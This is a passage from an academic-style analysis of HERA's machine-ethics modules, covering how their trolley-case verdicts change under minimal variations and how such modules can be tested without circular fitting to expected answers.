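The utilitarian module's verdict changes between five and six people, with a tie at five, and the double effect module's verdict changes between four and five. With these utilities, the double effect module's balance for throwing the switch is half the difference between the two utilitarian totals, so the results of the two numerical tests can differ only at a tie. The utilitarian module accepts a tie, while the double effect module requires a balance above zero. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" in the double effect formula would remove their disagreement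 at five people.

The Kantian verdict doesn't depend on how many people are on the side track, because their deaths remain side effects. The module would permit the bystander to kill six people to save five. Lindner and Bentzen's meritorious principle, which counts the people an act's goals benefit, would require this unless the modeller lists saving the six as a goal of refraining.

#### Means

The modeller turns the death into a means by using the one-variable footbridge equation, under which the five die unless the one person is killed. The double effect and Kantian modules then forbid the act, but the utilitarian verdict stays the same.

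*Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (Möllney, 2019), a German bachelor's thesis on computing the reasons for HERA's judgments, includes model files for the switch and footbridge cases. Comparing the files line by line would overstate the number of changes, because one uses the variable c2 for the death of the five and the other uses it for their survival, which makes the utilities and intentions look different too. Once the variable names match, only the equation for the five differs.

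The next row of the table adapts a case from Wiegmann and Waldmann's *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (2014). Three people stand on a track, and their bodies would stop an approaching train before it reached one person further along. Someone can push the three off the track, which saves them and lets the train kill the one. The rescue causes the death here, not the other way round. With five people instead of three, all three modules permit the act. So a death on the same causal chain as the rescue counts as a means only if it comes before the rescue.

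#### Aims and the act itself

Making the death an additional aim produces the same verdicts as making it a means. In the double effect module, the death violates the ban on intended harm when it is an aim, and the ban on harmful means when it is a means. In the Kantian module, the one person counts as a means in both cases, because a goal counts as a cause of itself under the but-for test.

The last two rows separate the double effect and Kantian modules. Giving the act a negative utility changes only the double effect verdict, and recording that the act harms the one person changes only the Kantian verdict. Both changes encode a judgment about the act without altering what happens to anyone on the tracks, so the flips show how each module responds to the modeller's judgments rather than to a different case.

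### When two changes interact

All three modules still permit throwing the switch if the modeller changes only the number of people on the side track, from one to four, or only the number on the main track, from five to three. If the modeller makes both changes, the bystander would kill four people to save three, and the utilitarian and double effect modules forbid the act.

In that example, whichever change comes second appears to cause the flip. The modeller can avoid this mistake by running every combination. There are 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models if the number on the side track varies from one to six, the death is a means or not and an aim or not, and the act is neutral or bad. The utilitarian module permits throwing the switch in 40 of them, the Kantian module in 12, and the double effect module in 4, all of which the other two modules also permit.

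The pattern comes from the choice of features and does not show that double effect is the strictest of the three theories. Adding the harmless emergency brake, for example, makes the utilitarian module forbid throwing the switch, while HERA's double effect module still permits it. Adding an entry for the act's harm to the one person makes the Kantian module forbid what double effect permits. The grid includes neither change, so it does not show these disagreements.

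Combinations also matter because one fault can hide another. If the act has utility −1 and the death is also a means, the double effect module forbids the act. Removing only one of these faults leaves the verdict at F because the other remains. A reader who started from this model and changed one feature at a time would conclude that neither fault matters, even though either fault alone is enough to forbid the act.

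### Extracting reasons from the formula

Lindner and Möllney's method finds such reasons without building a new model for each change. They treat the module as a logical formula about the case, with terms such as "the death is bad" and "pulling the lever causes the death", and look for the smallest combinations of terms that settle the verdict.

A sufficient reason, which logicians call a prime implicant, is a minimal set of statements that together guarantee the verdict. A necessary reason, or prime implicate, is a minimal statement that must be true for the verdict to hold, and it may take the form "this or that". Lindner and Möllney illustrate both with the formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)". Its prime implicants are "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3", and its prime implicates are "x1" and "x2 or x3".

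Their moral example has one person on each track and uses HERA's do-no-harm module, which forbids any act that causes a bad consequence. Pulling the lever sends the trolley towards the second person. The module forbids pulling it for one sufficient reason, that the second person's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each half of that reason is also necessary, because the module would permit the act if the death weren't bad or if pulling the lever didn't cause it.

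The module permits refraining, and the program finds two sufficient reasons for this verdict. One is that refraining causes neither the first person's death nor the second person's survival. The other is that refraining doesn't cause the first person's death and the second person's survival isn't bad. Both are true in this case, but the parts about survival sound odd as an explanation. Lindner and Möllney therefore also look for necessary reasons that form part of a sufficient one, adapting an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The only such reason here is that refraining doesn't cause the first person's death.

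(Anyone who reprograms the method from the paper should correct some misprints. The definition of "bad" has its sign reversed, and two of the four sufficient reasons listed for refraining name the wrong consequence.)

#### Overdetermination

The method runs into difficulty when each of several reasons is enough for the verdict. Suppose pulling the lever kills two people. Either death is a sufficient reason for the do-no-harm module to forbid the act, but neither is necessary, because the other would still make the act impermissible. The necessary reasons become statements such as "pulling the lever causes the first death or the second". None of them is part of a sufficient reason, so the short explanation that worked for one death isn't available here.

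The same problem occurs in the double effect example with two faults. The two sufficient reasons are that the act is bad and that a bad death causes a good rescue. Listing both shows the reader what changing one feature at a time would miss. Lindner and Möllney recommend using the full lists of sufficient and necessary reasons when no combined reason exists.

The lists can take a long time to compute because the number of prime implicants may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining why refraining is permissible takes very little time under do-no-harm but several minutes under double effect on an ordinary desktop computer, even with only one person on each track. For a small model, running a few dozen variants may be easier.

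The two methods also differ in what they vary. The extraction treats "refraining causes the death" as a statement that could be true or false while most others stay fixed. In the model, making it true requires a new equation, such as one in which the first person dies exactly when the agent refrains. Under that equation, pulling the lever also stops being a but-for cause of his survival. Changing one reason in the list can therefore require a change to the model that alters other reasons too.

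The extracted reasons may not be the kind a person would give. Lindner and Möllney use the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. "I visit you, because visiting is not bad" is a correct explanation under HERA's deontological module, but a friend would expect to hear about care. The module does not contain the term "care", so searching its formula cannot produce it.

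### Comparing a robot's plan with an alternative

Later work lets users choose the comparison. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) illustrates this with a care robot and an elderly man named Frank, from the film *Robot & Frank*. A moderator who wants to understand the robot's plan suggests a change to it. The system produces an alternative plan that follows the suggestion, tests both plans under an ethical principle the user chooses, and explains how their permissibility differs.

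*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) develops this approach and tests it with users. Explanations of a single plan and explanations comparing two plans both helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning. This is evidence that people can learn a module's principle from its explanations, but not that the module represents the theory it is named after.

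Two plans may differ in more than one feature, in which case they aren't a minimal pair. If a user asks the robot to leave out a lie, the planner may have to replace several later actions that depended on it. The new plan might then cause less harm for reasons unrelated to the lie. To isolate the lie's effect, a reader would have to put the lie back and keep the replacement actions, where the planning model allows it.

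### Experiments that vary the same features

Psychologists use similar pairs to study what affects people's moral judgments. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examined people's tendency to judge harm more severely when it results from an action rather than an omission, when it is a means rather than a side effect, and when it involves physical contact with the victim. When asked to justify their judgments, participants generally appealed to action and contact but not to the distinction between means and side effects. A feature can therefore affect people's verdicts without appearing in the reasons they give.

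Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, varied two features together: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the agent caused it directly or only started a process that caused it (personal force). In one scenario, a driver can avoid a young mother and her child by hitting an old lady. In the impersonal version, the driver swerves into a scaffold, which collapses on the old lady.

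Each participant saw only one combination of the two features and responded to ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would prevent a greater harm. The next table gives the percentage of those dilemmas in which participants said they would perform the act. The first experiment used only personal scenarios.

| Experiment | Participants | Impersonal, side effect | Impersonal, means | Personal, side effect | Personal, means |
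|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | not tested | not tested | 71% | 39% |
| 2 | 88 | 73% | 44% | 55% | 41% |
| 3 | 300 | 78% | 56% | 66% | 41% |

In every comparison, acceptance was lower when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. It was also lower with personal force in both experiments that varied it. It is much less clear whether the two features interact. According to Ludwig and colleagues, earlier work by Joshua Greene and others found that the distinction between means and side effects mattered only when personal force was present. Experiment 2 found the opposite pattern: making the harm a means lowered acceptance by 29 percentage points in impersonal dilemmas but only 14 in personal ones. In the larger, preregistered Experiment 3, the drops were 22 and 25 points respectively, and the interaction was not significant. Ludwig and colleagues suspect that the interaction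 in Experiment 2 was a false positive, though they note that differences in scenarios or questions might explain why it was not found later.

#### Separating two tendencies

A participant who rejects a harmful act may be strongly averse to harm or may care little about the total outcome. To separate these explanations, Ludwig and colleagues gave every participant a second version of each dilemma, in which the harmful act no longer produced the better outcome. In the second version of the driving scenario, a group of children replaces the old lady.

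They then calculated two numbers. U, for utilitarian inclination, is the rate at which someone rejects the act in dilemmas where it makes things worse, minus the rate in dilemmas where it makes things better. D, for deontological inclination, is the latter rate divided by 1 − U. For example, someone with rejection rates of 90% and 40% has a U of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a D of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Ludwig and colleagues expected that making the harm a means would raise D and leave U unchanged, because the outcome stays the same. In Experiment 3, D rose from 0.49 to 0.66, but U fell from 0.46 to 0.25. The other two experiments showed the same pattern.

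This result is a reason not to use human data to judge a utilitarian module. When a death becomes a means, people's "utilitarian inclination" (U) changes a great deal, but the module's totals stay the same, as they should under act utilitarianism. A programmer who adjusted the module to match U would therefore make it less utilitarian. U is a statistical measure of how people respond to outcomes, and Ludwig and colleagues say that it doesn't require anyone to hold the philosophical theory.

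#### Effects of order

People also respond to the order of the cases. Wiegmann and Waldmann report that people are less likely to approve of throwing the switch if they have just considered pushing a man off a bridge, but considering the switch first doesn't make them more willing to push. Wiegmann and Waldmann explain this by the causal structure of the cases. In the switch case, the death isn't on the causal path from the act to the rescue, so people can focus on that path without thinking about the death. In the footbridge case they can't, because the death is on the path.

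HERA's modules evaluate each model separately, so they have no order effects. A researcher who shows both cases in a minimal pair to the same person may be measuring the effect of order along with the effect of the feature. Ludwig and colleagues avoided this within-person comparison by giving different combinations to different people, although their participants still judged 20 dilemmas in a row.

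#### What people's judgments can contribute

The experiments can help a modeller decide which features to look for. HERA's models, for instance, don't represent personal force. Putting a scaffold with utility 0 between the car and the old lady changes none of the verdicts in the switch table, as long as the modeller attaches the harm to her death in both versions. But a modeller who dislikes hands-on harm as much as the participants did might give pushing a negative utility, or record that the push itself harms the victim. The double effect or Kantian module's verdict would then depend on personal force, even though neither formula includes it.

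The percentages don't show what double effect or Kant's ethics implies. In Experiment 3, participants accepted harm as a means in 41% of personal dilemmas and rejected harm as a side effect in 22% of impersonal ones. Neither figure is evidence for or against double effect, which is a claim about what people are morally permitted to do. The participants were mostly young German students, and they said what they would do themselves. Ludwig and colleagues warn that people may be less approving when asked whether someone else's act is acceptable.

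### From a flip to an explanation

A single change in a story often changes several features. When the group of children replaces the old lady, the number of victims and their age both change. In the switch case, a modeller who gives the bystander a wish to kill the one person must add it to the list of intentions for the double effect module and to the list of goals for the Kantian module. If the modeller forgets the second entry, the double effect module forbids the act but the Kantian module permits it.

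Two models of the same story can also use different equations. Kuhnert and colleagues give the hijacked airplane the same equations as the boat, so the passengers die if the military shoots the plane down or if the plane crashes. In Möllney's file, the passengers die if the military shoots or refrains. Both models give the same outcomes, but in Möllney's, switching off the shot leaves the passengers alive because refraining is off too. The do-no-harm module permits both options in the first model and forbids both in the second. A reader who compared Möllney's airplane with HERA's boat to study the difference between passengers and crew would instead be measuring the effect of the different equations.

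Even a minimal pair shows only what drives the module's verdict, not what the underlying theory requires. The double effect module forbids throwing the switch once the side track holds five people, and the number is certainly what changes the verdict. But the doctrine requires a proportionately grave reason, and a defender could doubt that saving five people justifies killing four, so the exact threshold comes from HERA's formula. Likewise, the Kantian module ignores numbers because it tests only who is used as a means. A Kantian who thought the bystander must not kill six people to save five could appeal to a duty that this test leaves out.

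The utilitarian column needs the same caution. The act's own utility doesn't affect its verdict, but only because HERA's sum leaves out the utilities of actions. To represent a consequentialist who thinks a killing is worse than a death, the modeller would have to enter the killing as a consequence.

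## Testing modules without assuming the answers

A modeller who enters a killing as an extra harm usually knows beforehand which verdict the entry will produce. This is a general problem with the way programmers test theory modules. A programmer writes a formula for a theory and runs it on a canonical case, a dilemma from the literature on which most philosophers agree about the theory's verdict. If the module gives a different verdict, the programmer changes the formula or the scenario model and tries again. Once the verdicts match, the programmer cites them as evidence that the module captures the theory. But the programmer would have gone on making changes until they matched, so the match is weak evidence. (Results in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.)

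### Circular tests in published work

The clearest example is the deontology module in the planning version of HERA's principles. Lindner and colleagues define a plan as permissible under deontology when every action in it has a utility of at least 0. They give pulling the lever in the switch case a utility of 0 and pushing the man in the footbridge case a utility of −1, on the assumption that pushing is inherently bad. The module therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man, as many readers would expect of a deontologist, but it checks only whether each action's utility is negative. If a modeller swaps the two numbers, the module forbids pulling the lever and permits pushing the man, even though the outcomes of both actions are unchanged.

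Lindner and colleagues deliberately let the modeller call an action good even if all its effects are bad. That is a reasonable way to store a moral judgment, but it makes the module impossible to test on cases. Ten actions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of verdicts, and the modeller can produce any of them by labelling each action good or bad. The formula also lacks the explanation a deontologist would give for why pushing is wrong and pulling is not.

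The choice of examples can also predetermine a result. In the 2017 HERA paper, Lindner and colleagues say they chose their three principles because these evaluate the paper's three dilemmas differently. The table therefore can't show how often the modules disagree, though it does prove that they can, since that takes only one example.

Lindner and Bentzen are more cautious about their Kantian module. They write that their examples "do not prove it correct in any formal sense" and offer them as a way to discuss its appeal, but they still conclude that the formalization deals well with Kant's own examples of strict duties. In the suicide example, the verdict depends on whether the modeller records death as a benefit to Bob, so the module's agreement with Kant partly reflects the modeller's knowledge of what Kant thought.

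In their drowning case, the basic formula permits Bob to let Alice drown, so they adjust it by adding the meritorious principle. They mention that one could also read Kant as requiring Bob to protect as many people as possible from harmful circumstances, and that this would give the same result. The case therefore can't settle which addition is right. The two would differ if Bob had to choose between rescuing Alice and giving concert tickets to two friends who lack nothing. The meritorious principle would select the tickets because they benefit more people, while the other condition would select the rescue.

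Olson used hard cases to choose an interpretation of Kant. He prefers the practical reading of "contradiction" partly because it can handle violent acts, for which the logical reading needs a second kind of contradiction. Since he picked the practical reading with such acts in mind, a correct verdict on murder adds little support for it. He also prefers it because it needs no assumptions about people's natural purposes.

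### In defence of fitting modules to cases

A programmer can reply that agreement with canonical cases is a minimum requirement. A module that did not check whether a harm was a means to an end would not implement double effect, and the footbridge case quickly tests for this. Failures on obvious cases are especially useful. For example, Dennis and Fisher realised that they had misunderstood the double effect conditions when their smart home did not start an evacuation.

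Philosophers also adjust principles to fit cases, using a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with considered judgments about cases and some general principles, look for conflicts, and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. In the wide version, the judgments and principles must also fit background theories and arguments. If ethicists can work this way, it seems unfair to accuse programmers of cheating when they do the same.

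Reflective equilibrium, though, is a way to find out what is right, whereas a theory module should represent what a particular theory implies. If a utilitarian module permits pushing the man off the footbridge, someone using Rawls's method might give up utilitarianism. The programmer, however, has no reason to change the module, because act utilitarianism does permit the push if the only consequences are one death and five rescues. Adjusting the module until it forbade the push would make its verdict more popular, but the module would no longer represent act utilitarianism.

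A programmer can legitimately adjust the formula to fit the theory's texts and the verdicts that its defenders accept. This works if the same formula must cover every case and each change has some justification besides the verdict it produces. For example, Lindner and Bentzen took their meritorious principle from a passage in Kant, and they reported the wasted-talent case as a failure although they could have forced the right verdict. The method fails when the programmer adjusts an entry for a single case, such as by giving pushing a utility of −1, which settles the footbridge case but provides no guidance on the next one.

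Tuning a module to a theory's expected verdict also fails when the theory's defenders disagree, because there is then no single verdict to expect. Some defenders of double effect reject diverting the trolley, and Kant scholars dispute the loop case. A programmer who tunes a module to one side's answer has encoded that side's view and should label the module as such.

### Tests that break the circle

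#### Cases held back from the design

The programmer can settle on the formula first, test it on cases that weren't used to write it, and report every result. In the planning version, the deontology and double effect modules both permit pulling the lever and forbid pushing the man off the bridge, so these two cases can't distinguish between them. Suppose someone can save a man by pushing him out of the trolley's path. If pushing keeps its utility of −1, both modules forbid the rescue, which no deontologist would do. If the programmer resets pushing to 0, both permit the rescue, but the deontology module now permits the footbridge push as well. The double effect module still forbids that push because the model treats the man's death as a means. So only the double effect module has any basis for its footbridge verdict other than the number assigned to pushing.

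The care robot's lie to Mr. Smith is a partly independent test of the Kantian module. HERA's designers had published the case in 2017, but Lindner and Bentzen do not use it as an example in their 2018 paper. Both readings permit the lie, though few Kantians would.

A held-back test case needs a new structure as well as a new story. In Kuhnert and colleagues' models, the hijacked airplane case has the same equations as the boat case, so a module that has passed one will usually pass the other. A held-back case also needs an agreed answer to show which module is right. Many modules give different verdicts on the loop case, but it can't be used to score them because the right answer is disputed.

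#### Encoders who do not know the expected verdict

The person who writes the scenario model can unintentionally influence the result. To check for this, a researcher could give the story and the model format to several people who have seen neither the module's formula nor the expected verdict, and then run the module on each of their models. If the verdicts vary, the result depends on the encoding. The two published models of the hijacked airplane are an unplanned example of such variation, since HERA's do-no-harm module permits both options in one and forbids both in the other.

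Trolley stories are a poor choice for this test, because anyone who has read about them will recognise the heavy man on the bridge. A disguised version would work better, such as one in which a lorry's brakes have failed and the only way to stop it before it hits five people is to steer an occupied car into its path. Encoders would have to think about what stops the lorry. To use the planning version's deontology module, they would also have to decide whether steering the car is bad in itself, and the module's verdict would be whatever they decided.

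#### Removing one condition at a time

A double effect module permits an act only if all its conditions hold. Removing a condition can therefore turn an F into a P, but never a P into an F. If removing a condition changes no verdict in a set of cases, those cases provide no evidence that the programmer got the condition right. The next table applies this test to the verdicts on acting in HERA's three dilemmas and the planning version's two trolley cases.

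| Condition removed | Switch (HERA) | Boat (HERA) | Lying (HERA) | Switch (planning) | Footbridge (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | P | F | P | F |
| The act | P | P | F | P | F |
| No intended harm | P | P | F | P | F |
| An intended good | P | P | F | P | F |
| No harmful means | P | P | P | P | F |
| A positive balance | P | P | F | P | F |
| The act and no harmful means | P | P | P | P | P |

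In HERA's three dilemmas, only the ban on harmful means affects the verdict on acting. A module with just this ban would give the same three results, so those results can't show that the other four conditions are correct.

In the planning version, pushing the man violates two conditions, which Lindner and colleagues list as separate reasons. The first is that pushing is bad, which they stipulated by giving it a value of −1. The second is that the man's death is a means, which they computed from the model. Removing either condition leaves the verdict at F because the other still applies. But if the modeller gives the man's position and his death separate variables, the second reason no longer applies, and only the stipulated −1 forbids the push.

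To test HERA's other conditions, a programmer needs cases that violate exactly one of them. Four variants of the switch case will do:

- The act itself has a utility of −1.
- The bystander also aims at the one person's death.
- The bystander throws the switch without aiming to save anyone.
- Five people are on the side track, which brings the balance to 0.

HERA forbids throwing the switch in all four variants, and each verdict changes to permissible if the programmer removes the relevant condition. The printed formula applies the ban on intended harm only to consequences, so the bad act in the first variant violates only one condition. A reader can then ask whether defenders of double effect would forbid the act in each variant.

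The same test exposes a gap in the Kantian examples. In every act that Lindner and Bentzen report as forbidden, the person used as a means benefits from none of the goals. Deleting their other requirement for treating someone as an end, that no goal harms the person, would therefore not change any published verdict. A case that tests this requirement would need one goal that benefits the person and another that harms her, such as a surgeon who operates both to cure a patient and to steal her kidney. The module forbids this operation only if the requirement is kept.

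#### Comparing the formula with a text

A reader can also compare a formula with the text it is meant to represent, without running any cases. The passage behind the meritorious principle is about the duty to further the ends of others, but the formula counts how many people an action's goals benefit. These differ because a benefit that someone doesn't want furthers none of their ends. A robot that applied the formula could therefore meet its duty to help by forcing unwanted improvements on people.

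The result depends on which text the module is compared with. Singh's program follows Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant in permitting a lie to a murderer about where his victim is. Kant rejected such a lie when he applied his own theory in a 1797 essay, so "Korsgaard's practical interpretation" would be a more accurate label for the program than "Kant".

#### Properties that hold for every model

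A proof about all possible models doesn't need canonical cases. Some proofs relate one module to another, such as the proof that do-no-harm permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits. Others can concern properties that a theory seems to require. For instance, if an act is forbidden and causes a harm, making that harm worse should never make the act permissible.

HERA's double effect module has this property. If a consequence already has negative utility and the modeller lowers that utility further, its sign stays the same, and so do the verdicts on the first four conditions. The balance falls if the act causes the consequence and otherwise doesn't change, so no condition that failed before can now succeed. The utilitarian module also has the property, because the change lowers the total utility of any option that includes the harm at least as much as that of any alternative.

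Another reasonable requirement is that an unrelated event that happens whatever the agent does should not affect whether the agent may act. HERA's double effect module meets this requirement because it weighs only what the act causes. The planning version does not, because a death in a distant hospital can make it forbid pulling the lever.

Testing for general properties can also reveal problems that don't show up in familiar examples. Neither trolley case, for instance, would show that do-no-instrumental-harm is sometimes stricter than do-no-harm. But a bad module can still have the right properties. For example, a module that permits everything never changes an F to a P when a harm gets worse, because it never returns an F.

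### Two kinds of property that programmers can check

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have checked in their own systems into two categories. The first concerns whether a program correctly implements its ethical reasoning, which often means showing that it always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory. The second, which they check with specific scenarios, concerns whether the programmer has identified the right ethical rules. They compare this to the traditional distinction in software engineering between verification (did we build the system correctly?) and validation (did we build the correct system?).

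Their example of the first category is a robot that follows Asimov's laws, which require it to protect humans, then obey them, then protect itself. When a person walks towards danger, a planner suggests places where the robot could intercept them, and a separate program compares the suggestions. Dennis and Fisher used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. For each law and each pair of tasks, it tried all three possibilities: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. If the three laws vary independently, this gives 3³ = 27 combinations for two tasks and 3⁹ = 19,683 for three, including some that no consistent ordering could produce. The check confirmed that whenever the robot chose a task that violated the third law, every other available task violated the first or the second. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that it did not show that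 Asimov's laws are desirable for a robot to follow.

The example for the second category is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. It ranks harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. It may be able to land in a field with power lines, in a field with people in it, on an empty road or in an empty field. The model checker went through every combination of available sites (15 with at least one available) and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft uses the road only if it can't use the empty field.

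This kind of scenario test covers far more situations than a few hand-picked examples, but it is still circular because Dennis and Fisher first decided what the aircraft should do. That is appropriate for an aircraft, which has to behave as its developers and users want. A theory module also raises the question of whether its rules are the theory's rules, which falls under neither category. A "Kantian" module could implement its formula perfectly and behave well in every scenario even if the formula had little to do with Kant's ethics.

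#### Why approval by stakeholders is not enough

Some developers respond to moral disagreement by asking a system's stakeholders, the people it affects, for their values and priorities. The developers write these into the program explicitly, and the stakeholders approve them. On this view, the program is correct by construction and needs no further check.

Dennis and Fisher reject this because people can approve every entry in a model without foreseeing what the entries imply together, as the smart home showed. Checking a general property can catch such a flaw. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home evacuates during a fire regardless of the time of day and other background conditions.

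Dennis and Fisher argue that developers can't always question stakeholders more thoroughly, because a system might learn its users' values after deployment. They suggest that such a system could retest itself on standard scenarios and flag preferences that conflict with standard ethics. This protects users from some bad outcomes, but somebody has to decide what counts as "standard ethics" in each scenario.

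### How researchers have evaluated existing systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest compared the system's output with an external standard, and the other half used some kind of formal proof. The survey lists HERA as having no evaluation. This seems a little harsh, since HERA's designers present the three dilemmas as an evaluation by example, which would count as informal under the survey's categories.

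Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for the field and no agreement on what the correct output should be. They discuss public opinion, the views of ethicists and the law as possible standards. Public opinion varies between cultures and can be badly wrong, as it was when many people accepted slavery. Ethicists disagree about fundamental questions, and critics dispute whether they have any special expertise. The law doesn't cover most everyday lies. These objections matter less if the standard is used to decide what a theory implies rather than what is right, because a Kant scholar can say what Kant's theory implies without accepting it.

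The survey also suggests that the difficulty matters less in practice, because people mostly agree about ordinary situations and dilemmas like the runaway trolley are rare. That is reassuring for someone building a care robot but less helpful for testing theory modules, because a situation in which all the theories agree can't show whether a programmer has encoded any one of them correctly.

#### The ethical Turing test

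Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues proposed. A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The ethicist's answers provide an outside standard as long as the ethicist did not also supply the cases or rules used to build the machine.

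The number of matches can mislead. If the ethicist permits the act in 80% of the dilemmas, a machine that permits everything will match 80% of the answers. The test also compares only verdicts, not the reasons for them. To adapt it for a theory module, a researcher would have to ask the ethicist what the theory implies, even if the ethicist rejects the theory. The researcher would then have to choose cases where rival theories disagree.

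#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Dyoub and Lisi's own method uses a reference model built with domain experts. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot estimates the risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then decides whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again immediately. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Dyoub and Lisi first checked the rules for structural errors, such as contradictions and loops, and found none. They then compared the rules with the reference model and found that the robot's model left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and a rule that used them.

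After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi tested two reference cases. In the first, the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8. The program multiplies the lower number by the rule's certainty, 0.9, to get a degree of high risk of 0.72. This passes because the experts required more than 0.7. In the second case, the degree for "try again later" should also exceed 0.7, but they get only 0.64 and conclude that the model still contains errors. Their calculation omits the last rule's certainty, 0.8. Including it gives 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.51, so the shortfall is larger than they report.

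To their credit, the test could fail and did. But the reference model's first three rules and their certainty values are the same as the robot's, so agreement on those rules is not independent evidence. There are also only two reference cases.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while a robot is running. Experts judged whether the rules for an assistive care robot were clear, complete, correct and in line with the relevant values. A separate quantitative analysis measured how well the system enforced the rules and how long this took. Separating the two is useful because a system can enforce a bad rule well. However, the researchers chose experts who were easy to reach (a convenience sample). Expert review also has the same weakness as stakeholder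 approval, since an expert can find each rule sensible and miss what several of them imply together.

*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for evaluating ethical understanding, has categories for several ethical theories. Crowdworkers wrote the examples and labels, and three or four others judged whether each label was appropriate. The final label follows the majority, and the dataset leaves out examples on which the judges were evenly split. This procedure makes the labels more reliable as a record of ordinary people's views, but it removes contentious cases, which may include many on which theories differ. A high score in the deontology category would show agreement with crowdworkers about fairly clear examples, and a system could achieve it without representing any philosopher's version of deontology.

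## Deciding whether a remaining disagreement belongs to the theories

Suppose two modules still disagree after a reader has checked the output format, the causal equations, the numbers, the reading of each theory and the treatment of refraining. The difference belongs to the theories if it meets five requirements:

1. It remains when both rows become permission sets.
2. It remains under every equivalent encoding that the theories leave open.
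3. It remains across the range of numbers that defenders of the theories could accept.
4. It remains under the main rival readings of each theory.
5. Each verdict follows from a clause in that theory's own texts.

A difference that fails may still belong to a narrower version of a theory, if the reader can name the version. Otherwise it is an artifact. The rule also covers agreements, but each verdict has to pass separately, because two modules can agree when only one of them represents its theory correctly. (Results in this section without a named source are hand calculations from the published definitions.)

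The emergency brake case shows why the fifth requirement is needed. When the bystander could stop the trolley without hurting anyone, HERA's double effect module still permits throwing the switch, while the utilitarian module forbids it. The modules still disagree if we separate the collision from the death, rescale the numbers in any way, or adopt Quinn's revision of the doctrine. But no text on double effect permits a harm that the agent could avoid without sacrificing anything, so the disagreement comes from HERA's formula.

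### Two objections to the rule

The second requirement covers only the encodings that a theory leaves open. Otherwise, the rule may be too strict for vague theories such as double effect, which has no exact test for when a harm is close enough to a means to count as one. A modeller can always split a harm into a neutral event and a harmful copy, so if the requirement covered every equivalent encoding, no prohibition on a harmful means would ever belong to the doctrine. A verdict belongs to a vague theory if every acceptable way of making the theory precise produces it. For example, defenders of double effect disagree about where closeness ends, but they agree that using a man's body to stop a trolley falls within it.

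Perhaps few verdicts pass even this weaker test. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that each of the main Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications or is "significantly underdetermined". If he is right, many rows in verdict tables can represent only particular versions of theories. That is a reason to label the rows more narrowly, since a looser test would credit the theories with answers they don't give.

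The other objection is that somebody has to judge which numbers are defensible. A reader who makes that judgment after seeing the verdicts can keep the disagreements they like and discard the rest. It would be better if someone who knows the theory's literature set the defensible range beforehand and the modeller published it with the table. The judgment is sometimes easy, since nobody who defends double effect would accept a utility of 0 for survival, the value that made the module forbid a harmless rescue.

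Consequentialism is harder to judge because its defenders have proposed so many ways of valuing outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes "Schefflerian utilitarianism", which gives each outcome two scores, the utility for everyone except the agent and the total utility with the agent's own share multiplied by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative does better on both scores.

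Suppose the bystander is himself the person on the sidetrack. HERA's utilitarian module requires him to throw the switch and die. The Schefflerian version lets him do either, because throwing scores higher on utility for others, by 5 to −5, while refraining scores higher, also by 5 to −5, on an adjusted total that multiplies his own utility by ten. The encyclopedia concedes that this multiplier seems arbitrary, and a judge could reasonably exclude it. In HERA's published switch case, the judge doesn't have to decide whether to exclude it, because the bystander has nothing at stake and throwing scores higher on both measures.

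### HERA's table

The next table applies the rule to every cell of the table that Lindner and colleagues published.

| Module and case | Published verdicts | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, switch | throw P, refrain F | Classic utilitarianism: lives count equally, and throwing saves more of them. |
| Utilitarian, boat | throw P, refrain F | Classic utilitarianism: the man dies either way, and throwing him saves three. |
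| Utilitarian, lying | lie P, refrain F | The modeller's numbers: no utilitarian text fixes the cost of the false belief or the chance that the lie works. |
| Double effect, switch | throw P, refrain N/A | P: a common version of the doctrine, which Anscombe and others reject. N/A: HERA's convention that refraining causes nothing. |
| Double effect, boat | throw P, refrain N/A | P: the choice of variables. N/A: HERA's convention. |
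| Double effect, lying | lie F, refrain N/A | F: the choice of variables, and a ban that covers minor harms. N/A: HERA's convention. |
| Pareto, switch | throw P, refrain P | The Pareto principle: each option spares someone who dies under the other. |
| Pareto, boat | throw P, refrain F | The Pareto principle: throwing the man saves three and leaves nobody worse off. |
| Pareto, lying | lie P, refrain P | P for lying: the Pareto principle. P for refraining: HERA's comparison of consequences instead of people. |

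#### The lie to Mr. Smith

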